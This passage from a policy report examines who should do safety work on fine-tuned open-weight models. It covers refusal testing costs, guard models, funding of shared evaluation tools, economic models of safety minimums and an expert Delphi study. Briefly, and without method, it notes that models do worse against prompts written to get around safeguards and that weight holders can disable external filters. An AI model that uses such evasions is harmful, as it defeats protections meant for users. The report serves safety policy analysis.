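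| Read the difference | Compares the scores and reads a sample of answers | None | Some statistics, and the specialist again |
| Add a guard model | Writes rules, sets a threshold and repeats the tests | Up to about $1,080 a month | The specialist, to write the rules |
| Publish | Reports both models' results in the model card | None, unless it wants the official test | Care over what the result supports |

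Installation should take an afternoon. The full library needs about 35 GB of disk space, and up to 100 GB for tests that run in isolated environments. The engineer could run the demo questions with MLCommons's own free program or write a short script to load them into Inspect.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to 60 of the 1,200 demo questions, or 5%, and the fine-tuned model does so for 108, or 9%. With *n* questions, the difference between the two rates, with its 95% margin, is

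$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

That gives four percentage points, plus or minus two, so the fine-tuning almost certainly weakened the model. The company would also want to know whether the model's answers about self-harm got worse. If only 100 of the questions concern self-harm, the margin of error for that group is seven points, and a rise from 5% to 9% could easily be chance. The 12,000 practice questions would cut the margin to about two points, but the company has to ask MLCommons for them.

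The guard model costs the most because it runs for as long as the product does. Renting a graphics processor at $1.50 an hour costs $1,080 a month, more than 80 times the price of the $13 test. A company with spare capacity on the processor that runs its chatbot could run the guard there, and Ponak says an ordinary computer chip is enough when traffic is low. After adding the guard, the company should repeat the harmless questions as well as the harmful ones, since pupils ask about the Holocaust, drugs and explosives for good reasons.

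Publishing is harder than it should be because MLCommons doesn't allow teams to publish demo or practice results. To publish, the company would have to run a different public set of harmful questions or apply for the official test. If it uses another set, it should name the questions, the judge and the settings so a school could repeat the comparison.

### What shared tools cannot do

A team can unintentionally train a model to pass a public test. MLCommons offers the offline practice test for adjusting a model repeatedly until it does well. After 20 rounds, a good score partly reflects how well the model has been fitted to those particular questions. The official test uses secret questions to guard against this. A small team can protect itself by setting aside a third of its questions and using them only once, just before release.

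A good result is also weak evidence of how a model handles deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AILuminate rated several leading models "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but that all the models tested did worse against prompts written to get around their safeguards. Ordinary use is the better test for accidental damage, but a start-up shouldn't present a good result as proof that its chatbot resists misuse.

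Guard models protect people only where someone runs them. Casper and colleagues say that a user with the weights can trivially disable an external filter, and many honest users will not install one because it is extra work.

Nobody can safely publish a complete test for dangerous knowledge. For example, a realistic test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs correct answers to grade against, and those answers would help an attacker. The alternative is a service that runs the test in private and returns only the result. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, lists secure testing facilities among the things researchers need to work on (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A small team would need such a service only if its training data related to a dangerous field.

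Shared tests also need constant maintenance. *Inspect Evals*, a September 2025 funding request from Arcadia Impact, which then ran the library, reports that the organisation had asked the UK institute to pay for three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. Arcadia Impact estimated that answering users promptly took at least 68 hours of engineers' time, and it expected to have fewer than 45. Some tests crashed, and others stopped working when Hugging Face updated its software. Others gave wrong results without any warning, which is the worst outcome for a small company, because a three-person team would probably believe a suspicious score that the UK institute's staff could check themselves.

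### Whether small teams use them

There is little sign so far that many small fine-tuners use these tools. Arcadia Impact published every statement of support it received for its request. Five came from technical staff at the UK institute, three from people who had contributed code, and none from a start-up testing its own product. Moonshot gets 19 downloads a week from Python's main software library, according to depscope's *aiverify-moonshot*, an automated listing that would miss copies taken from other sites. Many of the companies in Singapore's latest round of tests are large, including a hospital, a property developer and a Thai bank's technology arm. None of the published descriptions of the 13 projects in that round mentions fine-tuning.

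The best example of a small user is the messaging app Kyodo, which ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* presents as a small team that uses Coop to protect its members. ROOST says that Coop caught threats Kyodo had previously missed, and Kyodo's chief executive says that it transformed how the company protects people. Another adopter, an unnamed company with tens of millions of users, estimates that Coop cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. Both examples concern messages between people more than a fine-tuned model's answers.

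Low use is not surprising when nobody requires the test and most fine-tuners don't know they need it. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Free tools make a safety duty cheaper to meet, but few people will look for them unless they have that duty. Training software could raise use more than publicity could by offering, as its default last step, a test that compares the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning.

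### Who should pay

The sums are small, but the money has been hard to find. Arcadia Impact estimated that three full-time staff would cost £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 (roughly $490,000) a year. That is $490 a year for each of 1,000 teams, or $49 for each of 10,000. AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda helped cover the $50,000 shortfall through the funding site Manifund, and both said a larger funder should take over. A separate contributor to Inspect was asking for $10,000 for the next month's work, according to Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*.

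Foundations and individual donors are good at starting projects like these but poorly suited to funding their upkeep. Governments are better placed to pay for that, since British and American testing bodies already rely on Inspect Evals and have no models of their own to sell. But public budgets change from one contract to the next, so a government should commit funding for several years.

Original developers could pay too, since their models create much of the need for tests. They already fund ROOST and support MLCommons. Because MLCommons rates some of their products, they should have no say in choosing the test questions. A compulsory levy would be fairer than donations, but it would be hard to collect from foreign developers such as Alibaba. Guard models are a more natural contribution. Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its own training data and moderate its own chatbot, so releasing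 it probably cost little extra. Hubs are best placed to pay for running tests on the models they host.

Whoever pays for shared testing tools, the funding should come before any legal duty to use them. A law requiring every fine-tuner to test with Inspect today would make thousands of small firms depend on a library whose maintainers were recently struggling to fix its bugs.

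## Where in the supply chain safety effort does most

A common view in law and economics is that a safety duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, known as the cheapest cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in a 1970 book on accident law. The rule works well when only one party can take a given precaution. The duty to filter weapons research out of a base model's original training data belongs to the developer, because a fine-tuner cannot do it. Since a developer cannot test a derivative it has never seen, the $13 refusal test has to fall on the fine-tuner or on a hub that hosts the model.

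The rule is less helpful when both parties can reduce the same risk. The economist Steven Shavell, who put much of accident law into mathematical form, looked for the combination of precautions that makes the total cost smallest. If the developer spends *x*, the fine-tuner spends *y*, and *H* is the expected harm that remains, the aim is to minimise

$$x + y + H(x, y)$$

Suppose a medical chatbot would cause $100,000 of harm if nobody took precautions. The developer could spend $10,000 and cut the harm to $40,000, or the fine-tuner could spend $8,000 and cut it to $50,000. If both act, the remaining harm depends on whether their precautions prevent the same failures.

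| Who takes precautions | Spending | Total cost if the precautions prevent different failures | Total cost if they mostly overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer | $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Fine-tuner | $8,000 | $58,000 | $58,000 |
| Both | $18,000 | $38,000 | $56,000 |

The fine-tuner's precaution is cheaper, but the developer's reduces the total cost to society more. Society does best with both precautions if they prevent different failures, and with only the developer's if they overlap. A regulator therefore has to know how the precautions interact as well as what each one costs.

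The table also assumes that a duty on one party leaves the other's behaviour unchanged. Two recent economic models drop that assumption and reach different conclusions.

### How a weak minimum can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between an original developer and a fine-tuner. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. They then agree how to divide the revenue from the finished product. The developer builds a base model with safety level $s_0$, and the fine-tuner raises it to $s_1$. If either walks away, both earn nothing. Their profits are

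$$\text{Developer: } \delta r s_1 - c_0 s_0^2 \qquad \text{Fine-tuner: } (1-\delta) r s_1 - c_1 (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is what the product earns for each unit of safety, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the cost of improving it. The costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The table shows the game's results when *r*, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1 and the revenue is split evenly. The units are abstract, so only the comparisons matter.

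| Minimum set by the regulator | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the fine-tuner | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the fine-tuner | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.60 for the fine-tuner | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1.00 for the fine-tuner | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the fine-tuner | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

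With a minimum of 0.40, final safety falls by a fifth. The fine-tuner has to reach 0.40 whatever base model it receives, so the developer can stop spending on safety. The developer's half of the revenue drops from 0.25 to 0.20, but the developer saves more than that in costs. The fine-tuner does all the safety work and earns much less, though still more than it would by refusing the deal. A minimum of 0.30 has no effect because a product that unsafe would bring in too little revenue for the developer to want it. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe.

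That arithmetic keeps the revenue split fixed. In their own numerical example, Laufer and colleagues let the developer and the fine-tuner choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. A minimum safety level of 0.49 for the fine-tuner alone then lowers final safety only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. The developer barely reduces its investment, but its share of the revenue rises to almost 88% and the fine-tuner's profit falls to zero, which would be disastrous for a small firm.

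The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both players get some of the revenue, some weak safety minimum for the fine-tuner lowers safety. They also solved almost 50,000 versions of a game in which the players choose performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the minimum was just below the level the players would have reached without it. In an example with three fine-tuners, a safety minimum for the fine-tuners alone made two of the three products less safe.

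The last row of the table is the best case for sharing the duty. Setting minimums for both the developer and the fine-tuner doubles the final level of safety, and both earn more than they would with no rule. They could not reach this outcome by agreement, because if the developer voluntarily raised its own level to 0.50, the fine-tuner would still add only 0.25 and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. A law that sets both minimums lets each rely on the other to do its part.

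### Minimum standards in a competitive market

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that minimum standards do not backfire in an economic model where one developer sells access to its base model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. Accidents cost the firms money, for example when a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. More safety training makes accidents rarer.

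The developer first decides how many safety examples, *n*, to train on. It then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm next decides how many safety examples of its own, *k*, to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's effective amount of safety data is

$$E = k + (n+1)^{r}$$

The exponent *r* lies between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the revenue *r* in the previous game). A firm's own examples count in full because they match its task, while the developer's examples count for less. Each additional example helps less than the one before. Every firm therefore has a target for *E*, where one more example would cost as much as it saves in accidents.

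Suppose 100 firms each have a target of 100, and *r* is 0.5, so *n* examples from the developer are worth roughly √*n* to each firm. Every example costs the same, whoever produces it. The developer charges a flat fee and captures half of the gain from its safety work.

| Rule | Worth of developer's data to each firm | Each firm's own examples | Effective total per firm | Examples produced by everyone |
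|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 75 | 100 | 8,125 |
| Each firm must reach 80 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 8,125 |
| Each firm must reach 120 | 25 | 95 | 120 | 10,125 |
| Developer must train on 2,500 examples | 50 | 50 | 100 | 7,500 |
| Developer must train on 14,400 examples | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |

No rule in the table lowers the total. A weak minimum for the firms changes nothing, because they already exceed it. A moderate minimum for the developer does not change the final level, since each firm cuts its own work by as much as the developer adds. But it saves money, and 2,500 upstream examples is the cheapest way for 100 firms to reach a level of 100 each. The developer would not produce that many voluntarily, because it pays for all the data and recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. In this market, the developer's underinvestment makes safety about 8% more expensive without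 making customers less safe, provided the firms make up the difference.

Strict rules raise safety, but they can also drive the developer out of the market if fees no longer cover its costs. A very strict minimum for the firms could have a similar effect by leading them to abandon the technology. Doubling the value of the developer's data from 120 to 240 would take four times as many examples.

Tsoy also finds that, while the firms still produce some safety data themselves, subsidizing them raises the final level of safety, whereas subsidizing the developer mostly shifts safety work from the firms to it. A free public set of safety examples would act as a subsidy to the firms. Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability between the developer and the firms affects neither safety nor profits, because the developer raises its fee to cover its share. A developer that gives its model away has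 no fee to raise, so making it liable would be a real burden and might discourage it from releasing the weights.

### Why the two economic models disagree

According to Tsoy, the difference arises because Laufer and colleagues' game has simpler costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining. The equations point to two mechanisms.

In Laufer and colleagues' game, a fine-tuner under no rule adds the same amount of safety to any base model. If the developer does less safety work, the final product is less safe and earns less, which discourages the developer from cutting back. A required minimum weakens this deterrent because the fine-tuner must make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's market, firms already make up any shortfall from their own safety target because accidents cost them money, so a minimum below that target gives the developer no further assurance that they will do so.

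The two papers also differ in when the firms agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer and fine-tuner agree on revenue shares before either invests, so the developer loses nothing by pushing safety costs onto the fine-tuner. In Tsoy's market, the firms buying the model bargain over fees after seeing how much safety work the developer did, and they will pay less if they expect to do a lot of the work themselves.

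A start-up selling software to hospitals probably resembles Tsoy's firms, because it could lose customers or be sued over a serious mistake. A hobbyist who uploads a story-writing model loses nothing when the model goes wrong, so they have no safety target to reach and may add no safety data.

Neither economic model fits open weights well. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a developer that earns no share of a fine-tuner's revenue puts no effort into safety even without a rule, so a weak minimum has no effort to discourage. Tsoy includes open-weight models only as an alternative that improves the firms' position when they bargain over fees. Alibaba earns no fee from someone who downloads Qwen and fine-tunes it at home, so it needs other reasons to make Qwen safe, such as its reputation, its paid services or the law. A rule for small fine-tuners therefore seems unlikely to make Alibaba do less,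 but fee income gives it little reason to do more.

A larger problem is that fine-tuners in both economic models can add safety but never remove it, even by accident. Both models also assume that everyone knows how safe the product is. A tutoring company that believes its chatbot still refuses harmful requests will not fix a gap it doesn't know about, whatever level of safety it is aiming for. A simple testing duty is valuable largely because it would correct that belief, a benefit neither model includes.

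### One developer or many fine-tuners

Tsoy's formula can also show when it is cheaper for the developer to do the safety work for everyone. With *r* = 0.5, 9,999 upstream examples are worth as much to each firm using the model as 100 examples it produces itself, since the square root of 10,000 is 100. If every example costs the same, it becomes cheaper for the developer to produce them once there are about 100 fine-tuners. Often the best approach is for both the developer and the fine-tuners to do some of the work.

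| Fine-tuners | Every fine-tuner works alone | Developer does everything | Cheapest mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 examples | About 10,000 | About 1,900 |
| 100 | 10,000 | About 10,000 | About 7,500 |
| 200 | 20,000 | About 10,000 | About 10,000, all from the developer |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | About 10,000 | About 10,000, all from the developer |

With 100 fine-tuners, total effort is lowest when the developer contributes about 2,500 examples and each fine-tuner 50. With about 200 or more, the developer should contribute all the examples. With thousands of fine-tuners, many of them building on Qwen, central effort is by far the better choice by this calculation.

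It is very sensitive to *r*, however, which measures how well the developer's examples carry over to a fine-tuner's task. For a target of *K*, the number of fine-tuners at which the developer's work costs the same as theirs is

$$m = K^{\,1/r - 1}$$

If *r* is 0.75, the developer needs only about 460 examples to give each firm the benefit of 100, and its approach is cheaper with as few as five fine-tuners. If *r* is 0.25, the developer needs 100 million examples, which would take a million fine-tuners to justify. Tsoy bases the form of the equation on learning theory, but 0.5 is only an illustrative value.

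The exponent probably varies with the subject. A request for help with fraud looks much the same whether someone sends it to a tutoring chatbot or a legal one, so a developer's training on such requests should carry over well to both. But general safety examples will do little to teach a pharmacy's chatbot about drug interactions, so the case for central effort is strong for common refusals but weak for specialist advice.

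The calculation also assumes that the upstream training survives fine-tuning, which refusals often don't. Suppose only a share *s* of its worth is left afterwards, so that a firm's effective data is

$$E = k + s\,(n+1)^{0.5}$$

If half survives, the developer needs about 40,000 examples, and the break-even point rises from 100 fine-tuners to 400. If a tenth survives, the developer needs about a million examples, and the break-even point rises to 10,000 fine-tuners. If nothing survives, no number of fine-tuners makes central training worthwhile. The surviving share would also differ between base models, as it did for Llama and Qwen in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

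A developer or public body could instead write one general set of safety examples for all fine-tuners to mix into their training data. If they used it, this approach would keep most of the savings from doing the work centrally, without relying on safety training that the next round of fine-tuning may undo.

### What 272 experts thought

Economic models show how parties might respond to a rule, but they depend on assumptions that nobody has tested on real fine-tuners. Another approach is to ask specialists who should act. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, people give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers, and can then change their own. The study covered 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to weapons.

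The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk and how vulnerable each actor was to it. Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Companies that supply computing power and data scored low on both.

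Small fine-tuners come closest to the study's category of specialised developers, which usually scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability, the same as general-purpose developers. Saeri and colleagues do not include specialised developers in their summary of the most responsible actors, but at least one participant rated both kinds of developer as primarily responsible because both decide a model's design and default settings. The experts agreed most about the actors with the highest ratings and less about those in the middle.

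The study is good evidence of what specialists expect, and it supports regulators' usual decision to start with original developers, but it is much weaker evidence of where a given amount of effort would prevent the most harm. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a government can score highly without being able to retrain any model. The experts did not rate the cost of precautions, which Calabresi's rule depends on. They also rated each actor separately, so a 5 for the developer does not imply that a fine-tuner should do less.

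The risks also went well beyond a chatbot that no longer refuses some requests. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Saeri and colleagues argue that, for the most severe harms, action further down the supply chain would come too late or on too small a scale. This makes sense for a model that could help build a weapon, but it is less convincing for a clinic's chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose, because the firm that fine-tuned the chatbot is well placed to find the fault.

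One participant compared the developers at the top of the chain to social media companies, arguing that platforms should bear most of the responsibility for false information even though individuals share it. For open-weight models, however, a hub such as Hugging Face is more like a platform than a developer such as Alibaba is. The analogy could therefore support duties on hubs as much as on developers.

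Better evidence would show which organisations depend on one another and where a change would reach the most people. Cen and colleagues built their map of the supply chain partly for this purpose. But they began their search with 36 large model providers and relied on public documents, so the map is most detailed around those companies and most likely to miss small fine-tuners that sign no partnerships and issue no press releases.
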